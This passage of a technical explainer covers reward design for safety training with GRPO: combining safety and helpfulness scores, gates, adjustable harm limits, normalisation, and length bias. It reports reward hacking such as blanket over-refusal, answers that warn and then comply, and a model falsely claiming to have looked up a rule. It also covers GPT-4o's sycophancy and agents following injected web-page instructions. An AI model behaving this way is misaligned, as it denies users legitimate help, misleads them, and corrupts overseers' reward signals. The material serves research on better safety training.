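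Multiplying the reward components works least well in the middle of the scale. In the worked example, the product is 0.4 for the partly unsafe answer and 0.1 for the bare refusal. The group's mean is 0.275 and its standard deviation is about 0.24, so the partly unsafe answer gets an advantage of about +0.5, and training makes it more likely. The problem is worse if the policy hasn't yet learned to offer safe alternatives. The group then contains only the other three responses, so the partly unsafe answer scores highest and its advantage rises to about +1.4.

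This may be acceptable if 0.5 means borderline content of low severity, as Yuan and colleagues intend, but not if it means half of a working attack. A team that wants to keep multiplying the scores can make the penalty steeper by raising the safety score to a power. With the fourth power, the partly unsafe answer scores 0.8 × 0.5⁴ = 0.05, below the bare refusal.

### Gates

A gate pays for helpfulness only if the response is safe enough:

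total reward = helpfulness if safety ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

With a threshold of 0.8, the partly unsafe answer scores zero and the bare refusal scores higher. The full unsafe answer also scores zero, so the policy no longer learns that the partly unsafe answer is less bad. If every rollout for a prompt falls below the threshold, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whereas a product would still give the least bad rollout the highest reward. The reward also jumps at the threshold, so if a grader's score for the same text varies between 0.78 and 0.82, the text will sometimes get the full reward and sometimes none.

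It is possible to keep the safety score and gate only the helpfulness:

total reward = safety + (helpfulness if safety ≥ threshold, otherwise 0)

The totals for the four responses are then 0, 1.1, 1.6 and 0.5, which is the company's ranking. These are the advantages under each method:

| Response | Sum | Product | Gate | Safety plus gated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe answer | −1.09 | −1.15 | −0.70 | −1.32 |
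| Bare refusal | −0.65 | −0.73 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | +1.53 | +1.36 | +1.71 | +1.32 |
| Partly unsafe answer | +0.22 | +0.52 | −0.70 | −0.50 |

The best experiment on gates comes from mathematics. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems correctly within a length limit. Keeping answers short was much easier, and the model learned that first, which hurt its accuracy. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed its behaviour. The team then added a gate, giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. With their own training method, accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight had a more predictable effect with the gate in place. The same probably holds for safety, where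 refusing is an easy way to earn the safety reward, but they didn't test that.

Gates can also depend on the policy's reasons. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), the policy has to write a short plan before it answers, and the reward depends on whether the plan correctly identifies the threat. The base reward is:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
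| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 is meant to stop the policy from refusing everything without understanding the prompt. But it also means that, after a wrong plan, an unsafe answer scores higher than a safe one. The full reward adds separate weighted terms, including one for safety, but these correct the order only if together they favour the safe answer by more than 0.5.

A gate can also control other parts of training. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that trains the model to respond in the same way when the standard formatting around a user's message is hidden. The term applies only to rollouts whose safety score passes a strict threshold, so that it doesn't reinforce bad answers.

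### A limit on harm with an adjustable multiplier

All of these methods require the designer to decide in advance how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm. The alternative is to set a limit on harm and let the training software find the price. This approach goes back to Safe RLHF, published by Dai and colleagues in 2023. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, Safe RLHF trains a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. It then looks for the policy that does the following:

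maximise average helpfulness − KL penalty, subject to average cost ≤ limit

In practice the software trains on helpfulness minus a multiple of the cost, and adjusts the multiplier as it goes:

total reward = helpfulness − multiplier × cost

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (average cost − limit))

In the worked example, let the cost be 1 minus the safety score. The four responses then have an average cost of 0.375. With a limit of 0.05, a step size of 1 and a starting multiplier of 1, each update adds 0.325 to the multiplier as long as the policy's behavior stays the same. After two updates the multiplier is 1.65, which is above 1.4, so the bare refusal now outranks the partly unsafe answer. If the average cost later drops below the limit, the multiplier falls and the order can reverse.

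*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots, argues for this method over a fixed penalty because, with a fixed weight, a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking the safety limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combine the method with GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They set each cost to 1 if the model broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of attempts may break the rule, which is much easier to discuss with colleagues than a weight of 1.4.

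However, the limit applies to an average, which can hide frequent failures on some kinds of prompts. Harmful prompts make up 40% of the company's training set. If only those prompts can produce harm, a limit of 5% over all prompts allows unsafe answers to 12.5% of the harmful ones, and the company could meet the limit by adding more harmless prompts, such as requests for cover letters. It would do better to apply the limit to harmful prompts alone, or to set a limit for each kind of harm. Even then, a policy could fail every time on one rare kind of request and stay within its limit.

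*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that an adjustable multiplier doesn't guarantee a result that is both safe and as helpful as possible. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit, but this still controls the average cost rather than the cost of each response. Other successors have replaced the average with a high-confidence guarantee or turned the whole problem into supervised learning. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the original form and uses ready-made reward and cost models for chat. Girgis and colleagues tested their GRPO version on a simple grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, so its value for handling harmful requests to a chat model is still mostly untested.

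### When one component drowns out the others

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also has an effect on weights that is easy to miss. Girgis and colleagues show that a component's effective weight is:

effective weight = chosen weight × (standard deviation of the component ÷ standard deviation of the total reward)

A component that varies a lot within the group therefore counts for more than the designer intended, and one that hardly varies counts for less. Here are four invented rollouts, with equal weights on safety and helpfulness:

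| Rollout | Safety | Helpfulness | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1.39 | +0.34 |

The safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the helpfulness scores have one of 0.22, so helpfulness has about 4.5 times the influence. Training on the sum favours the two less safe rollouts. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this effect in a task unrelated to safety, where the reward on the larger scale dominated the training signal by a factor of about ten and left the other with almost no influence.

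Several teams now normalise each component separately and add the results afterwards, which produces the last column:

advantage = w₁ × (component₁ − its mean) ÷ its standard deviation + w₂ × (component₂ − its mean) ÷ its standard deviation + …

Liu, Dong and colleagues call their version GDPO, and it rescales the result once more across the whole batch. Their second reason for it is that, with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail components, ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better rollout passes one component or both, because its advantages depend only on which total is higher. GDPO gives twice the advantage for passing both. In five training runs on tool use with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they simply left out the division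 by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

Girgis and colleagues recommend normalising each component separately, particularly when the multipliers are adjustable. If the software adds the components before normalising, raising one multiplier also changes how much the other components count.

Separate normalisation magnifies tiny differences. If the safety scores in the table had been 0.99 and 0.98, the last column would be the same, although a difference of 0.01 in a guard model's confidence is probably noise. Separate normalisation can also reduce the influence of safety where safety matters most. In the bank-account example, the safety scores vary more than the helpfulness scores. When the two sets of scores are normalised separately and added with equal weights, the four responses get −0.39, −0.67, +0.83 and +0.22, so the bare refusal now ranks below the full unsafe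 answer. A safety weight of 2 corrects this ranking, but a weight the company had chosen by looking at raw scores might not.

Normalising each component separately also doesn't settle conflicts between components. If a group contains only unsafe answers that score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and bare refusals that score the reverse, every total is 1 and the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues say that their method still gives non-zero advantages in a case like this, but with equal weights the two normalised scores cancel exactly, so somebody has to decide which component matters more. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly argues that normalising separately is still a hidden form of weighting and leaves conflicting components pulling the model in opposite directions.

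### A five-part reward for a model that looks up rules

Wang, Wang and colleagues' design shows how these methods work together in practice. Their model doesn't memorise its safety rules. It can look them up in a document of 107 rules in 21 categories when it thinks a request may be risky. The reward has five parts:

| Part | When it applies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe response to a harmful prompt | 1.5 |
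| Safety | Safe response to a harmless prompt that sounds sensitive | 0.5 |
| Compliance | Answering a harmless prompt that sounds sensitive | 1.0 |
| Lookup penalty | Each faulty lookup, such as a missing argument | 0.4 |
| Invented rules | Pretending to have looked up a rule | Total becomes 0 |
| Format | Broken tool calls, or no reasoning or final answer | Reduces the total |

total reward = invented-rules factor × format factor × (safety + compliance − lookup penalty)

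The reward is designed so that the right response earns 1.5 on both kinds of prompt, while refusing a harmless request earns only 0.5. However, it doesn't reward indirect helpfulness, so on a harmful prompt a bare refusal earns as much as one that offers a useful alternative. Multiplying by the format factor can also make a negative score better. An unsafe answer with one faulty lookup scores −0.4, but if the format factor for a broken response is zero, breaking the format as well would raise the score to 0.

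During training, the model looked up rules more and more often, even when it didn't need to. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the makeup of each group of rollouts. When most rollouts in a group look up a rule, most of the update comes from them. They therefore give rarer behaviour more weight. If six of eight rollouts look up a rule and two don't, a basic version of their formula multiplies the advantages of the six by 0.67 and those of the two by 2, which gives both kinds the same total weight.

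On the 8-billion-parameter model, the average safety score over five tests rose from 97.2% after training on example answers to 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Average over-refusal fell from 15.0% to 4.3%, slightly below the original model's 5.1%. This is an unusually good result, because most methods improve one of these measures while worsening the other. It is less certain, however, because the same family of guard models graded both the training and the tests. Also, most of the fall in over-refusal came from OR-Bench-Hard (from 43.8% to 5.2%), and the harmless training prompts came from a larger collection in the same series. XSTest, which was not a source of training prompts, still showed a clear improvement, with over-refusal falling from 12.4% to 5.6%.

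### Rewards for an agent's whole trajectory

An agent can do harm halfway through a task and still end with a refusal. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to enter the user's password. One agent refuses at once, while another opens the login page, starts typing and then stops. A grader that looks only at the final message might give both the same score.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, deal with this by comparing whole trajectories, meaning everything the agent did from beginning to end. The agent makes a plan, may stop to write down a safety check, and then either uses a tool, answers or refuses. For each task it produces four trajectories, and a language model compares them in pairs. A trajectory gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score lies between 0 and 3. The total reward is:

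total reward = comparison score (0 to 3) + format (0 to 2) − length penalty

If the judge ranks the four trajectories clearly, they score 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their advantages are then +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, provided they don't differ in format or length. The judge only has to rank an early refusal above a late one, not score exactly how much better it is.

The six comparisons always add up to six points, so the average comparison score is 1.5 whether all four trajectories are excellent or all four are terrible. That average doesn't measure whether the agent is getting safer during training, and the least bad of four dangerous trajectories still gets a positive advantage. A format score worth up to 2 points can also cancel two comparison wins, and the penalty for a single very long turn can cancel all three wins a trajectory can get.

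The results differ from model to model:

| Model | Harm score on harmful tasks | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Success of injected instructions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Qwen2.5 became much safer with little loss elsewhere. Phi-4 initially refused nearly half of the harmless tasks, and the method made it more useful but less safe on every safety measure in the table. One explanation is that the judge compares safety and appropriateness together, so the reward pushes cautious and reckless models in different directions. To ensure that safety never gets worse, a developer would need to add a limit or a gate.

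### Choosing a form

No experiment has compared all these forms on the same model and prompts, so there is no general winner. But a team can check most of what matters before it trains anything, as Mu and colleagues did with their rule-based rewards. The procedure takes a few days:

1. For each kind of prompt, list the responses that the policy might give. Take some from the starting model, and write others by hand. Include cheap tricks such as an empty answer, a stock phrase, broken formatting and a made-up lookup.
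2. Rank the responses by hand, using the behaviour policy, before looking at any scores. Allow ties.
3. Run the real graders and compute the total reward. Count how often it puts a worse response above a better one.
4. Compute the advantages too, with the same normalisation as in the training run. Repeat this for groups in which the best response is missing, since the policy may not produce it at first.
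5. If the order is wrong, change the weights or the form, and check the new version on responses that played no part in the change.

For step 3, Mu and colleagues counted the comparisons in which a response with some fault outscored the ideal one. Adding the rule-based part to the helpfulness score greatly reduced these errors for all three response types. They ran this check on responses held out from the fitting and used it to decide, before starting a training run, whether they needed more propositions or a different formula.

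Step 4 can change the choice. On the bank-account prompt, the simple gate ranks the bare refusal above both unsafe answers, but gives it a negative advantage when the group also contains a refusal with an alternative. Without that response in the group, the bare refusal gets an advantage of about +1.4. The policy therefore learns to refuse first, then learns to offer alternatives once it starts producing them, which is probably what the company wants. If the starting model never refuses such prompts, the gate gives every rollout zero reward and the policy can't start learning. The company should then either use safety plus gated helpfulness, which still separates a partly unsafe answer from a fully unsafe one, or first teach the model some refusals from examples.

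## Rewards that pay for refusing or for complying

Many reward designs give points for refusing or complying at the right time. "Compliance" is a risky name for such a component because researchers use the word differently. Mu and colleagues label a prompt "comply" when the model should do what the user asks. Yuan and colleagues score compliance with the content policy, which may require a refusal. Some graders also unintentionally measure only the outward form of policy-following, such as apologies, warnings and recited rules.

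### What each kind of compliance teaches

The table gives one point for each kind of compliance. The bank-account request is harmful, and the question about the frozen Python process is a boundary prompt.

| Prompt and response | Does what the user asks | Follows the safety policy | Has the outward form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account: full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank account: a warning, then full instructions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
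| Bank account: a safe alternative, no apology | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Python: the command | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Python: an apology and a refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model rewarded only for doing what users ask learns to answer everything, and training it this way on harmful prompts can remove safety behaviour it already had. If the reward instead depends only on whether a response looks safe, the model learns to apologise and warn but can still give the dangerous instructions afterwards. Wang and colleagues' model did something similar when it falsely claimed to have looked up a safety rule.

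Only the middle column ranks the responses correctly for both prompts. To fill it in, the grader must determine what the safety policy requires for each prompt and judge the response by its content, not its tone.

### What always refusing earns

Suppose the company from the earlier example gives one point each time the model refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. Its 5,000 prompts are 40% harmful, 30% boundary and 30% ordinary.

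| Behaviour | Harmful | Boundary | Ordinary | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refuse whatever sounds dangerous | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Decide correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

On the harmful prompts alone, a model that always refuses gets a reward of 1.0, the same as a model with good judgement. If the company used only harmful and ordinary prompts, a model that refuses whatever sounds dangerous would also get 1.0.

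GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so average rewards over the full mix play no part in training. Always answering earns more than always refusing on that mix, but this doesn't protect the company. If six of eight rollouts refuse a harmful prompt, each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58 and each answer gets −1.73, regardless of the other 4,999 prompts. If six of eight rollouts answer a boundary prompt, each answer gets +0.58 and each refusal gets −1.73.

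The mix of prompts determines how much each class contributes to the update. All the prompts train the same parameters, so training the model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones, unless enough harmless prompts counteract this. If the starting model answers all 1,500 ordinary prompts in every rollout, their advantages are zero and they have no such effect. The update then comes from 2,000 harmful prompts (57%) and 1,500 boundary prompts (43%), although the company thought that most of its data was harmless.

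A policy that has collapsed into always refusing is also hard to correct with more training. Every rollout for a harmful prompt scores 1 and every rollout for a harmless one scores 0, so the rewards within each group are identical and provide no learning signal. Apart from the KL penalty, nothing in the training moves the policy away from its average reward of 0.40, even though always answering would earn 0.60.

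Using a guard model's safety score as the only reward makes the problem worse. A bare refusal contains nothing unsafe, so it gets the top score even when the request is for a cover letter, and a model that always refuses scores close to 1.0 on any mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts helps only if the reward also measures whether the response was useful, as Yuan and colleagues' reward does by multiplying helpfulness and safety.

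Chen and colleagues use different rewards for the two classes:

reward on a harmful prompt = safety

reward on a harmless prompt = min(safety, average of safety, utility and honesty)

If a refusal to write the cover letter scores 1 for safety, 0 for utility and 1 for honesty, its reward is 0.67. A letter that scores 0.9 on all three earns 0.9. When the team removed this distinction from their full method on Qwen3-8B, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 1.2% to 7.8%.

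### Evidence of blanket refusal

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *f-GRPO & Beyond*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on prompts that call for either compliance or refusal, and scored the rollouts with a reward model trained on human preferences. After plain GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused to say how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, on the grounds that it couldn't support anything that "violates human rights". It refused a request for fake credit card numbers in similarly generic terms.

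Haldar and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and call the result degenerate refusal. They illustrate it with one safe and one unsafe prompt but don't report an over-refusal rate alongside, so the example doesn't show how often the fault occurred. Plain GRPO also didn't make their models safe. Adversarial prompts still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter version 62% of the time on one test and 67% on another.

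Their remedy adds examples of good and bad responses to the reinforcement learning:

loss = λ × loss on labelled examples + (1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss

With λ at one half, the small model refused the credit card request and answered the recycling question. The labelled examples keep training the model to give good answers to safe prompts, even when the reward model scores a refusal higher. On the larger model, one version of the mixed method scored 55.2% on an instruction-following test, against 43.5% for the same version without the labelled examples. Attacks rarely succeeded against either, and at about the same rate. Training on the labelled examples alone did about as well as the mixed method on that model, so it isn't clear that reinforcement learning added much.

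Chen and colleagues report actual rates. The table shows the XSTest results for all four of their models after plain GRPO, including the two given earlier. The last column shows each model's harmful-response rate, averaged over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Starting model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 8B | 0.4% → 25.6% | 52.0% → 13.0% |
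| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 1.2% → 6.4% | 57.9% → 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% → 2.0% | 26.0% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% → 0.8% | 29.8% → 33.0% |

After plain GRPO, the 8B distilled model refused 64 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and Qwen3-8B refused five, though each had refused only one before. Plain GRPO therefore doesn't always cause blanket refusal. Over-refusal rose most in the model that became safest and didn't rise at all in the one that became slightly less safe. That model's average got worse because of an odd jump on StrongREJECT, from 8.3% to 32.0%. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a team should check that the safety training had an effect before treating a low over-refusal rate as good news.

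A model can avoid most harmful responses without refusing many safe prompts. With the paper's full method, the 8B distilled model gave harmful responses to about 8% of the harmful prompts and refused only one of the 250 safe ones. Supervised fine-tuning can also cause over-refusal. DirectRefusal, one such method in the same comparison, raised it to between 32% and 50% on the four models.

Over-refusal figures can differ widely between papers. Liu and colleagues, who developed DeShortcut-Align, also applied plain GRPO to a 7B distilled DeepSeek model, apparently the same one Chen and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues report 70% over-refusal on XSTest, while Chen and colleagues found 6.4%. One reason is that Liu and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains an unwarranted warning. Another may be that their plain GRPO run probably trained only on harmful prompts, because it left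 out the step that supplied all the harmless prompts in DeShortcut-Align.

### Rewarding approval

The opposite fault arises when the reward measures whether the user liked the response. Suppose someone asks whether to put all their savings into one company's shares, and two rollouts praise the plan while two explain the risk. If the grader predicts a thumbs-up for praise and a thumbs-down for a warning, GRPO gives the rollouts that praise the plan +1 and those that explain the risk −1. This trains the model to be sycophantic, which makes it unsafe even though the user asked for nothing forbidden.

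OpenAI described the best-known case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes, which each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check.

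The tests before release didn't stop it. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A trial based on users' preferences will favour the same flattery as a reward built from their ratings, so it isn't an independent check.

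Sycophancy may also be harder to remove than other faults. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on ten failures in 2026 and reduced sycophancy the least, closing 26% of the gap, though longer training might reduce it further.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

A reasoning model could avoid over-refusal by considering what the user might want before it decides. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that current models rarely do this. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and scored both the reasoning and the answer for harm. Most of the reasoning stayed harmless, but when it became harmful, the answer usually became more harmful too. They conclude that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made.

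Their method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), rewards the model for following a harmful line of thought and then giving a safe answer. The idea is that a model which has worked out what a harmful reading of the prompt would involve can better tell whether the user really means it. On harmful prompts, the rewards are:

reasoning reward = min(harm score of the reasoning, 0.3)

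answer reward = 1 − harm score of the answer

Each harm score is the highest category score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that scores text for several kinds of harm. Because of the cap, the policy gains nothing from reasoning that scores above 0.3. On harmless prompts, the reward averages a general reward model's score with GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the policy refused.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and gave the total to the whole rollout. Answers quickly became about as safe as they could be, after which the reasoning reward dominated. The reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Next, they skipped rollouts whose answers already had the top safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, although its reward was meant to make it more harmful. This happened because safe answers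 tend to follow safe reasoning, and the policy was now learning mainly from the answer reward.

The version that worked calculates two advantages for each rollout and applies one to the reasoning tokens and the other to the answer tokens. These four rollouts are invented:

| Rollout | Harm in reasoning | Safety of answer | Advantage from the sum | Reasoning advantage | Answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
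| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.21 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.73 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.73 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.21 | −1 | −1 |

Rollout 3 explored a harmful reading but gave an unsafe answer. The sum discourages both, whereas separate advantages encourage the exploration and discourage the answer. The final method also updates the policy only on rollouts with a non-zero answer advantage, which keeps the reasoning reward from dominating once every answer is equally safe.

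They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench, a collection of boundary prompts. To test it, they measured how often the model withstood two automated attacks and how often it answered prompts from three over-refusal tests, then combined the results:

combined score = √((safety² + compliance²) ÷ 2)

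SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for a reward on the answer alone. An earlier 7-billion-parameter model from Kim's group scored 0.909. When an attacker replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text, SEAR's average answer safety on two sets of prompts was 0.901 and 0.815, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the answer-only reward. SEAR led the summed reward by only 0.007 and 0.017.

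The combined score is a poor choice because a quadratic mean favours uneven scores. A model that always refuses would score 1 for safety, 0 for compliance and 0.71 overall, slightly more than a model that scores 0.7 on both. The gains may well be real, but readers should look at the safety and compliance scores separately.

Results from competing rewards can also swing back and forth during training, so the team averaged the weights of four runs into one model. It did the same for its comparison runs, which makes the comparison fair, but one averaged model doesn't show how much single runs vary. Nobody yet knows whether the method works on a large model. The reasoning also contains harmful material by design. In one example, the model works through a blackmail scheme before it refuses. A company that shows users the reasoning couldn't use this method safely, and it would also have to decide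 whether its graders should read the reasoning at all.

### Removing surface cues

Liu and colleagues look for the cause of over-refusal in the prompt. They found that under plain GRPO, the model's refusals at first depended on the chat template, the standard markers that software puts around a user's message. For about the first 40 steps, reward and over-refusal rose together, and the model's safety came to depend more on the template. Between steps 40 and 100 that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, and they attribute this later rise to sensitive words such as "exploit". After step 100 nearly every rollout got the full reward, so the policy had little left to learn from.

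DeShortcut-Align tries to break both habits. To find the words that trigger refusals, it takes a harmful prompt that the model refuses, hides one token at a time and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes:

sensitivity = |average log-probability of the refusal with the token hidden − the same with the token visible|

It averages this over three versions of the prompt, which include all, part or none of the template. It then picks the most sensitive tokens, up to 15 but no more than half the prompt, and has GPT-4o write a harmless request that contains them. A prompt about attacking a website through "SQL injection" might become a question about protecting a website against it. For the 7B model, the team trained on 400 harmful prompts and 220 of these harmless ones. GPT-4o also graded the rollouts, with separate instructions for harmful and harmless prompts.

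The training with hidden formatting, described earlier, is meant to stop the model from relying on the template. It uses only rollouts that the judge scored above 0.8, and it starts in the second pass through the data so that it doesn't disrupt early exploration.

The table shows average over-refusal on three tests, and the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely.

| Model | Over-refusal: start / plain GRPO / DeShortcut-Align | Safe on harmful prompts: start / plain GRPO / DeShortcut-Align |
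|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 1.7% / 74.3% / 31.0% | 46.4% / 99.9% / 97.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 3.0% / 42.3% / 20.3% | 60.9% / 99.5% / 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.3% / 34.0% / 18.7% | 70.8% / 99.6% / 98.3% |

Over-refusal falls by roughly half, but safety drops by one to five points. The 7B model still fails on nearly a third of harmless prompts, up from fewer than one in fifty before training. In the same comparison, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues' method refused less (12.3%) but was much less safe (79.0%).

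Removing each half of the method shows what that half does. Without the harmless prompts, over-refusal on the 7B model went back up to 70.0%. Without the template training, over-refusal was 28.7%, slightly lower than with the full method, but hiding the template then lowered safety by 12.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the full method and 6.5 for plain GRPO. Teaching the model to ignore sensitive words therefore seems to make it rely more on the template, so a team that trains a model to ignore one cue should check whether it now relies more on another.

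It is less clear that finding the most sensitive words matters much. In a version of the experiment with supervised fine-tuning, over-refusal was 48.7% without the harmless prompts and 28.0% with them. When the team built the harmless prompts around randomly chosen words from the harmful ones, over-refusal was 35.3%, so random words achieved about two thirds of the reduction. But with random words, the model handled 80.2% of harmful prompts safely, compared with 85.9% with the most sensitive words. A small team could reasonably begin with hand-written boundary prompts and add the word search later.

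The method also covers only two kinds of cue. Liu and colleagues note that models may exploit other cues, such as the position of a phrase or quirks of a dataset. They haven't tested the method on models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

### Warning signs

These faults are hard to see in the average reward, as the rise in over-refusal between steps 40 and 100 shows. The overall refusal rate isn't much more useful for finding them. In the company's mix, a perfect policy refuses 2,000 of the 5,000 prompts, or 40%. A policy that refuses 1,400 harmful prompts and 600 boundary prompts also refuses 40% overall, but it answers 30% of the harmful requests and refuses 40% of the boundary ones. The company should plot refusals separately for harmful, boundary and ordinary prompts. If the harmful and boundary lines rise together, the policy is probably responding to surface cues.

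Stock phrases are another sign, and a program can detect them by counting how many responses to unrelated prompts share an opening or a long run of words. Some repetition is normal in hard refusals, which are supposed to be brief and alike, but it shouldn't appear in answers to harmless questions. Reading a sample of 20 rollouts makes it easy to spot problems that are almost impossible to see in an average, such as a reply about human rights to a question about recycling.

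Answers that warn and then comply are harder to catch. A program that searches for "I can't encourage this" counts such an answer as a refusal, even if full instructions follow. On harmful prompts, the company can delete the apologies and warnings and grade what remains. On harmless prompts, the same pattern is only irritating, but the company should count warnings separately from refusals, because a combined figure can't show which one training has changed. Kim and Kumar's judge instructions include a useful five-level scale for this, which runs from a direct answer, through hedging, to a refusal that lectures the user or ends the conversation.

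## Rewards that pay for length

Training can teach a policy to write longer answers that are no better or safer. The grader may score long answers higher, the designer may have put a bonus or penalty for length in the reward, or the training formula may treat long and short rollouts differently. A team needs to find out which of these is happening because each needs a different fix. Improving the grader, for example, won't correct a fault in the formula.

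### Graders that prefer long answers

People often choose the more thorough of two answers, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length as well as thoroughness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a correct solution stays correct however long it is. Each question came with a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). Padding the correct answer changed how often each model preferred it to the incorrect one. An older model favoured padded answers, while several newer ones marked them down, sometimes so much that the incorrect answer scored higher. The developers of the newer models had chosen their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

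Language models that grade from written instructions vary in the same way. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers padded with filler (+0.24 to +0.44 on the paper's scale), Claude slightly preferred the unpadded version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was missing content, every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. A team therefore has to test whether its own grader favors or penalizes padding.

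### A bias in the training formula

In its standard form, GRPO averages the loss over each rollout's tokens, so the weight on each token depends on how many there are:

weight per token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the rollout

| Rollout | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token | Weight with a fixed divisor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bad answer | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Long bad answer | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
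| Short good answer | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Long good answer | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the long bad answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one, so bad answers tend to grow longer. Good answers tend to get shorter, because training encourages each token of a short one more strongly.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and also found it in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't call for the division. The paper's correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every rollout, such as the maximum response length. The last column of the table shows the effect. A large constant makes every update smaller, but a higher learning rate can compensate. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because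 that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with both versions. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. The bias and the higher length limit may each explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains the bias in the same way, and found that a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it used incorrect responses as well as correct ones.

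A team can adopt the fixed divisor and still divide by the standard deviation, which the GDPO model needed in order to learn its format.

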